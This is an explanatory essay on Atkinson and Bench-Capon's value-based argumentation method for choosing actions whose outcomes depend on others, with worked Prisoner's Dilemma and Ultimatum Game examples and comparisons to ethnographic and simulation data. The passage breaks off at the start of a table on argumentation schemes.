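# Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon on the actions of others in value-based reasoning

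## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

*Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* is a research article by Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool. It appeared online in September 2017 and in volume 254 of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. It is about practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. An agent (a person, an organisation or a computer program) has to choose an action whose result depends partly on what other agents choose, without knowing what they believe or prefer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon want the agent to reach a decision despite this uncertainty and to be able to defend it by argument.

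Bench-Capon, who died in 2024, moved from philosophy to computing and spent much of his career on artificial intelligence and law. Atkinson wrote her doctoral thesis at Liverpool on persuasive argument about action, and the two had worked on the subject together for over a decade when the article came out. The article revises and extends two of their conference papers from 2016. *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* introduced the central idea and was runner-up for the Best Paper Award at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in The Hague. *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, presented two weeks later at the COMMA conference on computational models of argument in Potsdam, recast that idea as a set of reusable patterns of argument.

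### Why rational agents disagree about what to do

The starting point is the philosopher John Searle's distinction between two directions of fit. A belief has to fit the world. There is only one world, with one past, so if two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, and enough information ought to settle which. When making a decision, however, an agent is trying to make the world fit its desires, and many futures are still open. In their survey *Value-based Argumentation* (2021), Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of wanting higher taxes, which may come from ranking equality above economic growth. Someone with the opposite ranking will oppose the same taxes, and neither need be mistaken. Searle claims that such disagreement would survive even among perfectly rational agents with perfect information.

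The companion idea of an audience comes from Chaim Perelman, a theorist of argument with roots in jurisprudence. Whether an argument succeeds depends partly on the people it addresses, because they will accept it only if it appeals to something they care about. This literature calls the things people care about "values", meaning purposes or aspirations such as wealth, equality or generosity, not numbers. Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, add that values carry over from one situation to the next and that people rank them by importance. Formally, an audience is an ordering of values.

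In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon turned this into something a computer can evaluate. He built on Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation frameworks, in which arguments are points on a diagram and an arrow between two points means that the first argument attacks the second. Dung's frameworks leave out what the arguments are about, and each attack defeats its target unless some further argument defeats the attacker. A value-based argumentation framework adds a set of values, a label for the value each argument promotes, and a set of audiences. Argument A then defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

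Sarah can afford a holiday or a new car, but not both, so the arguments "book the holiday" and "buy the car" attack each other. The first promotes leisure and the second the pleasure of driving. Dung's original framework doesn't take these values into account. On a cautious reading, Sarah can accept neither argument, and on a permissive one she can accept either, with no reason to prefer one to the other. Ranking the values breaks the tie. If Sarah ranks leisure higher, the car argument's attack fails and the holiday argument's attack succeeds, so she books the holiday and keeps her old car. Atkinson and Bench-Capon contrast her with Jeremy, a "petrol-head", who ranks the pleasure of driving higher and so buys the car.

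The device also works for weightier disputes. In *Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court had to decide whether the fox already belonged to Post. One argument was that pursuit alone gives no title to a wild animal, a rule that keeps the law clear. The opposing argument was that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, a rule that encourages the useful activity of hunting vermin. The court preferred clarity and ruled against Post, but a court with other priorities could have accepted the same facts and found for him.

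Arguments about facts carry the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, so nobody can reject a fact because they would rather it were false. If no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each audience has exactly one set of acceptable arguments.

### From values to arguments for an action

All this assumes that somebody has supplied the arguments. To generate them, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an argumentation scheme, a template whose conclusion stands unless a challenge succeeds. Theirs has five slots. In circumstances R, the agent should do action A, because that leads to new circumstances S, in which goal G holds, and G promotes value V. If I take the 2.30 train so as to be in London by 4.15, for example, being in London is the goal, and the value is whatever makes being there worth the journey. Earlier schemes, by the argumentation theorist Douglas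 Walton, had a goal but no value, so when someone pointed out another way of reaching the goal, or a different goal, the scheme provided no way to tell which was better.

Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are the standard ways of challenging it. Atkinson's thesis listed sixteen for this scheme. Some concern whether the situation or the action's effects are described correctly. Others concern whether the action has a side effect that sets back a value, or whether an alternative would promote a better value.

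To make the templates computable, Atkinson and Bench-Capon needed a model of the world in which to look up what each action does. They took the action-based alternating transition system from Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek and added values to it, giving the model known as AATS+V. The model consists of states of the world, each described by which of a few chosen statements are true in it, and links between them, which are joint actions. A joint action, written *j* with a subscript, consists of one action by every agent involved. The agents act at the same time but need not cooperate. The joint action determines the next state. Each link also has a label for each value, recording whether the joint action promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. Once the model is stored in a database, simple queries can find arguments, since every link out of the current state that promotes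 a value yields one.

So an agent's choice of action determines only part of a link, because the same action appears in several joint actions and the other agents' choices determine which one happens.

### The 2007 method, and where it depends on other people

In 2007 Atkinson and Bench-Capon combined these pieces into a three-stage method, published in a long article in *Artificial Intelligence* and a shorter conference paper. In the first stage, problem formulation, the agent draws the map and decides which facts, actions and values are relevant. In the second, the epistemic stage, it works out where it is on the map. In the third, option selection, it collects the arguments, identifies which ones attack each other, and applies its own ranking of values.

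The conference paper, *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (2007), assigns every critical question to a stage. Eight of the original sixteen belong to problem formulation, seven to option selection, and one, whether the circumstances are as stated, to the epistemic stage. The move to joint actions required a seventeenth question, whether the others can act so that the agent's action leads to a different state from the one it hoped for. Atkinson and Bench-Capon put this question in the epistemic stage too.

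The method requires the agent to settle what other people will do as though it were a fact, like the current state of the world. This is a problem because ordinary inquiry can establish the current state, but other people will choose their actions based on their own values, and the approach assumes that values legitimately differ.

An example from the 2021 survey shows how much this can matter. It comes from 2011 work on British road policy and follows the 2007 method, even though the survey came out after the 2018 article. Many motorists break the speed limit and too many people die on the roads. The government can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Motorists can slow down or carry on as before. A third "agent", called Nature, represents chance and determines whether accidents fall. The four values are human life, the government's budget, compliance with the law, and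 freedom, which here chiefly means privacy. The model allows six joint actions.

| Government | Motorists | Accidents | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Carry on speeding | No change | Nothing | Nothing |
| Installs cameras | Carry on speeding | No change | Budget | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | No change | Compliance | Freedom |
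| Educates motorists | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Budget |
| Educates motorists | Carry on speeding | Fall | Life | Budget |

The government wants to argue for cameras on the ground that they save lives. Only the third row supports that argument, and it requires motorists to slow down and Nature to cooperate. The seventeenth critical question therefore raises two objections: motorists may ignore the cameras, and slower driving may not reduce deaths. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume, "in default of anything better", that motorists will slow down and that this will cut accidents. This assumption removes both objections, so the choice depends on how the values are ranked. If budget ranks first, followed by life, freedom and compliance, education is too expensive, saving lives outweighs the loss of privacy, and the government installs the cameras.

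If the ranking stays the same but motorists go on speeding, the government still installs the cameras, as the survey points out, but it loses the public justification that they would save lives. It installs them only because they also happen to be good for the budget. Both of the rows for education promote life, so a life-saving argument for education holds whatever the motorists do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list such an argument, which cites both outcomes, and the objection that motorists may not slow down is not directed at it. The argument fails because of education's cost, since this ranking puts the budget above life.

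### Two complaints about the old treatment

In the ECAI paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon break their earlier treatment of other agents into four steps:

1. Pick a desirable link on the map, judging by the values it promotes and demotes.
2. Argue for the agent's own part in that joint action.
3. Consider objections that the others may act differently, so that some other joint action takes place.
4. Answer the objections in one of two ways: (a) the values promoted and demoted by the other outcome are acceptable anyway, or (b) the others will not in fact act like that.

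Their first complaint is that an argument built this way supports the joint action, which nobody can perform alone. The government wants the joint action in the third row of the table, and recommends cameras because they appear in it. But cameras also appear in the second and fourth rows, which is why the objections in step 3 are always available. The government needs an argument for its own action, installing cameras, and that argument would have to consider every row that installing them might lead to.

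The second complaint concerns step 4. Answer (a) is harmless, since the agent only has to consult its own preferences. Answer (b) "is very often needed", according to the ECAI paper, and it requires assumptions about the others that the agent can seldom justify. As the COMMA paper explains more fully, an agent using the 2007 method to predict another has to guess how that agent will formulate its side of the problem, what it will assume and how it will rank its values, and then do the same for every other agent who matters. The other agent's assumptions will include some about the first agent, so the first agent has to guess those too. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call this a "serious defect" in their earlier account. I think the description is fair, since a method designed around differences in values relied on guesses about what those differences were.

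It is hard to get the missing predictions from a general theory of behaviour. The simplest theory is that other people are like oneself, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite earlier research in which agents that assumed this tended to perform badly. Classical economics assumes that people pursue wealth out of self-interest, but experiments rarely find them behaving that way. Even if a rational person *ought* to behave that way, an agent deciding what to do needs to know what others will do.

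In the ECAI paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore stop trying to predict what others will do, and set three objectives for a new method. First, it should take account of the actions of others within value-based reasoning without assuming anything about their beliefs and preferences. Second, it should be compatible with game theory (the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on several players) and with theories that weigh several criteria at once, so they use numerical weights and expected utility. It should still allow for altruism and for differences between agents. Third, it should present its reasoning as arguments and objections, so that an agent can put its case to someone else and have it challenged.

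## How can an agent compare actions without modelling the others?

In the ECAI paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon have the agent judge an action by the whole set of joint actions that contain it. For example, the government would judge speed cameras by all three rows in which they appear in the road-policy table, without having to predict which one will occur.

Their running example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives 3. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator nothing. A player who defects is sure of at least 1, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon measure gains and losses of money from that baseline. Besides each player's money, they consider guilt, which a player feels after defecting on a cooperator, and self-esteem, which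 falls when a player cooperates with a defector and feels foolish.

Two joint actions contain "I cooperate", and the other player gains money in both. Cooperating is therefore certain to promote the other's money, but it risks the player's own money and self-esteem. Defecting may promote the player's own money and cannot demote it, but it may demote the other's money and give the player a bad conscience. The player needs only the labels already on the map to find these reasons for and against each action. A player who cares only about their own money can defect without further analysis. A player who also cares about the other has reasons on both sides and needs to know how strong each one is.

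### Weights and expected utility

An older Liverpool method did not go this far. In *A Methodology for Action-Selection using Value-Based Argumentation*, Nawab, Bench-Capon and Dunne worked through the case of a head of department who asks students to write papers that they may or may not finish. The head ranks the values at stake, but they assumed enough confidence that the papers would appear and left the probability of success for later work.

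The 2016 papers bring in that probability, and to combine it with values they need what the COMMA paper calls a "common currency". The agent gives its most important value a weight of 1 and expresses the others as fractions of it, perhaps 0.6 for the second and 0.3 for the third. The calculation then has four steps:

1. For each joint action in the set, add the weights of the values it promotes and subtract the weights of those it demotes. Where a value comes in degrees, as money does, multiply its weight by the degree. The result is the joint action's utility.
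2. Identify the desired joint action, the one the agent hopes will result, and let p be the probability that the others act so as to produce it.
3. Find the joint action in the set with the lowest utility.
4. Multiply the utility of the desired joint action by p, multiply the lowest utility by 1 − p, and add the two. The sum is the expected utility of the agent's own action.

To apply this to the road-policy example, suppose budget weighs 1, life 0.8, freedom 0.5 and compliance with the law 0.2. These invented weights preserve the government's earlier ranking. If cameras slow the traffic and save lives, their utility is 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the worst case, motorists slow down but just as many people die, and the utility is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. If p is the probability of the first outcome, the expected utility of cameras is 0.5p − 0.3(1 − p), or 0.8p − 0.3. Doing nothing scores 0, so cameras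 are worth installing if p is above 0.375. The government can work out this threshold without predicting what motorists will do.

If the values are weighted rather than ranked, two lesser values can together outweigh a greater one. When the government only ranked budget above life, the cost of education ruled it out. With the weights above, education scores at most 0, because the weights of life and compliance (0.8 + 0.2) add up to the weight of budget. If the weight of life is raised to 0.9, education becomes better than doing nothing when p is high enough, even though the ranking is the same as before.

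### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

The table gives the utility of each joint action for a player who counts only their own money, for one who also gives the other player's money a weight of 0.5, and for one who adds guilt at a weight of 1.

| Player | Other | Player's gain | Other's gain | Own money only | Other's money at 0.5 | Guilt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
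| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | −1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. If the agent values only its own money, cooperating has an expected utility of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and defecting has 4p. Defecting is better for every p, so it is the dominant action, as in ordinary game theory.

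Now give the other's money a weight of w. The two expected utilities become:

- cooperating: p(2 + 2w) + (1 − p)(4w − 1)
- defecting: p(4 − w)

Cooperating and defecting are equally good when p = (4w − 1)/(1 + w), which is 0.67 at w = 0.5. The player should cooperate when p is below this crossover and defect when it is above.

The formula also gives the weights at which p stops mattering. Up to w = 0.25 the crossover is at or below zero, and defection dominates. At 0.25, the other's gain of 4, once weighted, exactly offsets the player's loss of 1 from cooperating with a defector. From w = 2/3 upwards the crossover is at 1 or beyond, and cooperation dominates, because defecting on a cooperator is no longer better. In the COMMA paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon write at one point that cutting the weight to 0.2 restores the dominance of defection and that any greater weight leaves some p at which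 cooperation is better. This is a small slip, since defection still dominates at a weight of 0.22. They use the correct figure, 0.25, in the sample dialogue that follows.

Between the two thresholds, the advice is to cooperate if the other player will probably defect, which is odd. It arises because a defector who meets a cooperator gains 4, and at w = 0.5 this is worth 2 to the cooperator, who loses only 1. In the COMMA paper's dialogue, one speaker objects that a weight of 0.5 would leave a player happy to cooperate and have the other defect. A parent playing against their child might well feel that way, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect most players to want to avoid it. Counting self-esteem at a weight of 1 lowers the score for cooperating with a defector from 1 to 0, and defection dominates again.

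Guilt, by contrast, favours cooperation. At a weight of 1, it lowers the utility of defecting on a cooperator from 3.5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so cooperation dominates. This requires some concern for the other's money as well, because a player who defects on a defector feels no guilt. If p is 0 and the player is indifferent to the other's money, defecting still has the higher utility.

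The definition leaves the choice of scale to the modeller. Money comes in degrees and guilt does not, so guilt at a weight of 1 is as bad as losing one point of money. If the modeller multiplies all the gains and losses by ten and keeps the weight on the other's money at 0.5, defecting on a cooperator scores 35 − 1 = 34 against 30 for mutual cooperation, and the same weight for guilt hardly matters. A weight therefore has a definite meaning only when the modeller also specifies the units for each value.

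### Many others as one

If n agents each have m possible actions, there are m to the power n joint actions, but an agent collecting sets of them does not have to distinguish every one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue in the ECAI paper that the agent cares about the outcome and not about who produced it. The labels on the map belong to moves between states, so two joint actions that contain the same action by the agent and lead to the same state promote and demote the same values for that agent, and it can treat them as one.

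An agent can treat everybody else as "a single other". If three people vote on an offer by majority rule, their votes can fall in eight ways, but four of these carry the offer and four defeat it, so the proposer has only two outcomes to consider. A government worried about tax avoidance doesn't need to know which citizens avoid tax, only whether enough of them do to make public services collapse.

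The voting rule still affects p. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suppose that one person in six would reject a fair offer, and note that a larger group then makes a majority for acceptance more likely and unanimity less likely. If each person accepts independently with probability 5/6, three people accept by majority with probability 0.93 and unanimously with probability 0.58. For five people the figures are 0.96 and 0.40. If everyone instead copied one person, both probabilities would be 0.83 for a group of any size. Treating the others as one shortens the list of outcomes, but to estimate p an agent still needs to know something about how they influence each other.

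### Risk and the worst case

According to the ECAI paper, an agent decides using its own preferences, its own beliefs and the degree of risk it is prepared to take. Neither 2016 paper assigns a number to that degree of risk. The weighted sum is risk-neutral, because a certain utility of 1 counts the same as an even chance of 2 or 0. An agent that dislikes risk can still argue informally, for instance by refusing to cooperate because that would put its own money in danger, but its dislike of risk does not change the expected utilities.

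The agent is cautious in the third step instead, where it assumes that if the desired joint action does not happen, the worst one will. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in the COMMA paper that an agent can rarely assign probabilities to all the alternatives. Assuming the worst gives a lower bound on expected utility, which they describe as always "safe".

The result closely resembles a rule proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz for choices in which no probabilities are available. As *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes it, the agent picks a number α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as α times its best outcome plus 1 − α times its worst. With p in place of α, the two formulas agree whenever the desired joint action is also the best one in the set. But α measures the agent's optimism or pessimism, which may differ from person to person, as Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich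 note in *What If We Only Know Hurwicz's Optimism-Pessimism Parameter with Interval Uncertainty?*. The number p is instead a belief about other people, so evidence can show that it is wrong.

The lower bound is safe for judging a single action, since the true expected utility cannot be lower. But an agent that compares actions by their lower bounds can choose the wrong one. Suppose the probability p that the others act as hoped is 0.5. Action A yields 4 if they do. If they don't, it yields either 3 (overall probability 0.45) or −4 (overall probability 0.05). Action B yields 2 if the others act as hoped and 1 otherwise. The worst-case rule scores A at 0 and B at 1.5, so the agent chooses B, although the true expected utilities are 3.15 for A and 1.5 for B.

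The rule treats a one-in-twenty chance of disaster as an even chance. B would be the better choice only if the probability of −4 were above about 0.29. An agent that knew all these probabilities could use them, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that the calculation would then be exact. But an agent that knows only that −4 is a remote possibility has no exact figures to use, and the worst-case rule takes no account of how unlikely −4 is.

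This problem cannot show up in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action has only two possible results, but it does in the speed camera example. If motorists ignore the cameras, the budget still benefits, and with the weights used earlier the utility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for the result the government hoped for. The rule nevertheless counts every failure as −0.3. Adding an unlikely bad outcome to the map can also make an action look much worse, so a modeller who thinks of more things that could go wrong will get more pessimistic advice.

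Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything between the best outcome and the worst. Gaspars-Wieloch warns that it can lead to "quite illogical and unexpected results", and combines it with Laplace's approach, which treats outcomes of unknown probability as equally likely. Treating A's two disappointing outcomes this way would give them an average of −0.5 and A a score of 1.75, ahead of B, but the agent would lose the guarantee that the true figure is no lower.

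### What the numbers cost

Eight years earlier, in *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008) had presented the absence of numbers as a strength. They studied an experiment in which one player divides a sum of money and the other takes what is given. They accepted that a weighted utility function might explain the players' behaviour, but thought it implausible that people have one ready in advance. They said that people are "really rather bad" at putting numbers on their aims and, following Searle, that preferences usually emerge from reasoning about a choice rather than existing beforehand. They added that some risks are too great to take for a small benefit, however unlikely the bad outcome, so no trade-off is possible.

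The 2016 method partly avoids the complaint about numbers, because a player does not need an exact weight for the other's money. Any weight from 2/3 upwards favours cooperation, and any weight up to 0.25 favours defection. Someone could reach a rough weight by seeing what each range implies, which is close to the process recommended in the 2008 paper. Because the method attaches utilities to moves between states, it also avoids another of the 2008 objections, that a utility attached only to final states cannot explain why people treat the same division of money differently depending on who held it at the start.

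But the method cannot represent an agent's refusal to trade one value for another. As p approaches 1, a loss on even the most important value counts for less, until some small gain outweighs it. An agent that ranks its values can reject the action because it endangers the top value, whatever the benefit to lower ones. An agent using weights would need a separate rule forbidding certain risks.

If an action is dominant, the agent can choose it without any view about p. In the middle range, p brings back some of the assumptions about other people that the method was meant to remove. A player with w = 0.5, for example, must judge whether the other is more or less than two-thirds likely to cooperate. This is far less than the old method required, since the player need not reconstruct the other's values or guess what the other believes. A record of how people have behaved in similar situations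 may be enough, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect agents to use such information where they have it to narrow the range of p.

They also point out that learning the other player is a relative or a teammate is a reason to expect cooperation, which raises p, but also to care more about the other's money, which raises w. A player with w = 0.5 who estimates p at 0.8 should defect, because p is above the crossover of 0.67. If the same news raises w to 0.6, the crossover rises to 0.875 and the player should cooperate.

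The test for dominance compares two actions at the same probability p. That suits the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither player can react to the other's choice. Motorists, though, might respond differently to cameras than to a training course, so the government may need a separate probability for each policy. When the probabilities can differ, an action is certain to be best only if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of every alternative. Cooperation fails this stricter test even with guilt included, since cooperating with a defector yields 1 while defecting on a cooperator yields 2.5.

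## Does the method reproduce how people play?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon tested their method on the Ultimatum Game. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a respondent. If the respondent accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the respondent would take it.

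People rarely play like this. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2003), Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and respondents rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but rejection rates did.

The other study that Atkinson and Bench-Capon wanted to match, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, found much larger differences. Field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, with a day or two's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia. Two economic factors explained 68% of the variation in these averages: how much a group gains from working together and how much its members rely on markets. The Lamelara hunt whales in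 canoes of a dozen or more people, so they need ways of sharing a catch, while Machiguenga families work almost entirely on their own. Sex, age and relative wealth did not predict what individuals offered. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players asked themselves what familiar situation the game resembled and acted accordingly.

### Six values and four offers

In value-based terms, people come to the game with an ordering of values that they formed in daily life. In the ECAI paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish four offers: very high (more than half), equal (half), fair (40% to 50%) and low (under 40%). The respondent can accept or reject each one, which gives eight joint actions. These actions affect six values.

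| Value | What promotes it | What demotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's money | Acceptance, more so for lower offers | Rejection |
| Respondent's money | Acceptance, more so for higher offers | Nothing |
| Generosity | Making an equal or very high offer | Nothing |
| Equality | Nothing, since the players start equal | Acceptance of an unequal offer |
| Proposer's contentment | Acceptance of a low offer | Rejection of a low, equal or very high offer |
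| Respondent's contentment | Accepting an equal or very high offer | Accepting a low offer |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon then try sets of weights, which they call value profiles. The first three profiles below represent kinds of society, and the others are illustrations.

| Profile | Proposer's money | Respondent's money | Generosity | Equality | Respondent's contentment | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
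| Neither cooperation nor exchange | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Cooperative | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| Exchange | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Equal |
| Illustration A | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fair |
| Illustration B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | Equal, then low as acceptance becomes likelier |

The proposer's contentment has no weight in any of these five. The cooperative and exchange profiles rank the equal offer above the very high one because both offers score the same on generosity and the respondent's contentment, but the very high one leaves the proposer less money.

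Illustration B has a crossover. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say which offers promote each player's money most, but not by how much, so working through the example requires some invented amounts. Suppose the sum is 24, an equal offer is 12, a fair one 10 and a low one 9. If the respondent accepts, the scores are:

- equal offer: 12 + (0.3 × 12) + 0.7 + 0.5 = 16.8
- fair offer: 14 + (0.3 × 10) = 17
- low offer: 15 + (0.3 × 9) − 0.5 = 17.2

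The proposer loses the same amount from a rejection whatever the offer, so that loss drops out of the comparison. An equal offer still earns 0.7 for generosity when the respondent turns it down. If p is the probability of acceptance, the equal offer is worth 16.8p + 0.7(1 − p) and the low offer 17.2p. The low offer becomes better than the equal offer once p passes 0.64, and the fair offer does once p passes 0.78. In the ECAI paper, both overtake the equal offer at about 0.6, with the low offer slightly ahead.

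These amounts also make the equal offer dominant for the cooperative profile, as in the ECAI paper, but only narrowly. If the low offer is 6 instead of 9, it is better than the equal offer whenever p is above 0.56. An offer of 6 out of 24 is 25%, close to what the Machiguenga offered. So one of the main results depends on amounts that Atkinson and Bench-Capon did not report.

### Respondents see the offer first

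These comparisons use the same probability of acceptance for every offer. But respondents see the offer before they decide, and they are more likely to reject a low one. According to Henrich and colleagues, respondents in industrial societies reject offers below 20% with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose a proposer who cares only about money can offer 15 out of 100 with an even chance of acceptance, or 50 with near certainty. The low offer earns the proposer 42.5 on average and the equal offer almost 50, so the proposer should split the money equally, although the low offer is dominant in the ECAI paper's calculation.

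The method allows for this. Atkinson and Bench-Capon write a separate probability for each joint action, and one of their sample arguments against a low offer is that the respondent may well reject it. But their crossovers don't reflect the difference. This matters for the test because a generous offer can come from generous values or from fear of rejection. Henrich and colleagues note that university students' offers are generally consistent with maximising income, given how often respondents reject offers. We may therefore learn little about the students' values from their offers.

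Some of the small-scale societies provide better evidence. The Aché of Paraguay rejected none of 51 offers, yet 94% of Aché proposers offered more than 40% of the stake. Aché hunters leave a kill at the edge of camp for others to find and share out, and Henrich and colleagues think some players saw the stake as a similar windfall. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) reports later experiments in 15 societies with both the Ultimatum Game and the Dictator Game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Within each society, Ultimatum offers tended to be only slightly higher than Dictator offers, which suggests that fear of rejection accounts for a small part of what those proposers gave.

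### How good is the match?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon match the cooperative and exchange profiles to the societies with the highest offers, and the money-only profile to groups like the Machiguenga. The most common Lamelara offer was indeed half, though the average was higher.

The match is weaker for low offers, because "low" covers everything from nothing to 39% of the stake. Machiguenga respondents accepted 20 of 21 offers, so a proposer who cared only about money should have offered next to nothing, but Machiguenga proposers offered about a quarter of the stake. The money-only profile is the purely selfish model, which Henrich and colleagues conclude fits none of the societies they studied.

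None of the three profiles produces a fair offer. Henrich and colleagues divided some societies and list results for 18 groups, eight of which had an average offer between 40% and 45%. In seven of those eight, the most common offer was half, so the averages probably mix equal splits with much lower offers, a mixture that a single profile for a whole society cannot represent.

A more basic problem is that Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights knowing the results. Each of the four offers is dominant for some profile in their examples, so the model could have fitted almost any average. Other values might fit equally well. The cooperative and exchange profiles give equality no weight, whereas Barr and colleagues could explain most of their data by differences in how much people dislike inequality. Barr and colleagues' test was stricter, because the preference people showed in their rejections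 also had to explain their offers. The exceptions included signs of vengeance and a few players who seemed to be showing off.

In the ECAI paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon call their result an encouraging preliminary and leave to future work a full study with a profile for each society and an evaluation of both roles. I think that is about right. In the abstract of their 2018 article, they go further and say that the model reproduces the ethnographic results, which they call an encouraging validation. In their 2021 survey, they add that the three profiles in the 2018 article predicted both offers and rejections "very close to the empirical results". The complaint that the method models only proposers therefore applies to the ECAI paper but not to the 2018 article.

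The survey also explains how a respondent might choose. Someone who receives an insulting offer accepts it if they rank their own money above their own contentment, and rejects it if they rank contentment higher. Only someone who ranks equality above both players' money should reject an offer above half. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea did reject such offers, about as often as unfair ones, so a high ranking for equality would reproduce their behaviour. But according to Henrich and colleagues, people in these societies often refuse large gifts because accepting one puts the recipient under an obligation and in a subordinate position. None of the six values covers this motive. A profile can therefore reproduce a choice while giving the wrong motive for it, which is awkward for a method meant to supply an agent's reasons.

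### Cooperating with likely defectors

The Prisoner's Dilemma is another case where the method doesn't match how people play. Under the method, a player who gives the other's money a weight of 0.5 should cooperate if the other will probably defect, and defect if the other will probably cooperate. Real players often do the opposite, and those who cooperate when they expect others to are called conditional cooperators. Henrich and colleagues describe many experimental subjects as willing to reward cooperators and punish non-cooperators at their own expense.

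At a weight of 1, guilt alone makes this player always cooperate and self-esteem alone makes them always defect, but the two together can make them a conditional cooperator. Suppose guilt and self-esteem each have a weight of 1 and the other player's money has a weight of 0.4. Cooperating then scores 2.8 if the other player cooperates and −0.4 if they defect, while defecting scores 2.6 and 0 respectively. The player should cooperate when p, the probability that the other player cooperates, is above 0.67, and defect when it is below.

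The extra values can repair the mismatch, but they also make the model hard to refute. By adjusting the weights on guilt, self-esteem and the other's money, a modeller can produce a player who always cooperates, one who never does, a conditional cooperator, or the reverse. A match between the model and people's play is therefore informative only if the modeller knows the weights beforehand. Atkinson and Bench-Capon propose an experiment in which researchers would first establish people's values, perhaps by questionnaire, and then compare how those people play with what their value profiles predict.

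### A simulation with human data

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared simulated players with people in the Ultimatum Game. They cite the ECAI paper as earlier work on how agents can argue from values, and test how well such agents represent human behaviour. Their human data are 5,950 proposals and replies from five earlier studies. They express each proposal as the amount the proposer demands out of 1,000, so a demand of 562 is an offer of 438.

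Mercuur and colleagues built several kinds of agent. Value-based agents weigh wealth against fairness, and the balance differs from agent to agent. Learning money-maximisers repeat whatever has paid well. Norm-followers do what they think the other side expects. A respondent, for example, accepts demands up to the average of those it has seen. To compare the agents with people's first-round play, Mercuur and colleagues let the learning agents play until their behaviour settled.

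| Players | Average demand | Share of demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 562 (95% interval 547 to 576) | 81% (76% to 85%) |
| Value-based agents | 561 | 82% |
| Learning money-maximisers | 551 | 60% |
| Norm-followers | 494 | 50% |

Only the value-based agents match people on both measures. The match is less impressive because Mercuur and colleagues chose the settings that came closest to the human averages. They fitted two averages by adjusting two numbers: the average difference between the weights for wealth and fairness, and how widely that difference varied among agents. In the best fit, fairness outweighed wealth by 0.55 on average. They did not fit the spread of demands, which was somewhat narrower among the agents than among people, with a standard deviation of 104 against 129. Still, the money-maximisers could not match both averages at any setting that they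 tried, and the value-based model used the same two values for both roles.

Over ten rounds, people's demands rose slightly, while their acceptance rate fell and then recovered. Value-based agents cannot reproduce this because they never change their behaviour. A mixed population of 32 agents, about 10 of them norm-followers, did better. Most of its averages fell within the human range, though its acceptance rate did not recover in the later rounds. Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable and norms let it change, towards human play in some settings and away from it in others.

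The simulation supports the idea that values help explain how people divide money. It does not test how Atkinson and Bench-Capon handle uncertainty about others, because its value-based proposers demand the split they like best without considering whether the respondent will accept.

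## How can the choice be argued over, and what does this offer ethical agents?

Comparing expected utilities gives an agent a recommendation, but other people have little to accept or dispute if they see only a number. In the COMMA paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore turn the comparison into three argumentation schemes. These are meant for an adviser telling a player what to do, or for two teammates working out what their side should do, not for arguments between the two opposing players of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

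### Three schemes and five questions

All three schemes conclude that the agent should perform some action, and they share four premises. These state the values the agent considers relevant, the weights of those values, the joint actions that contain the recommended action, and that action's expected utility for each probability p that the others act as the agent hopes. Each scheme also has a premise of its own.

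| Scheme | Additional premise |
|---|---|
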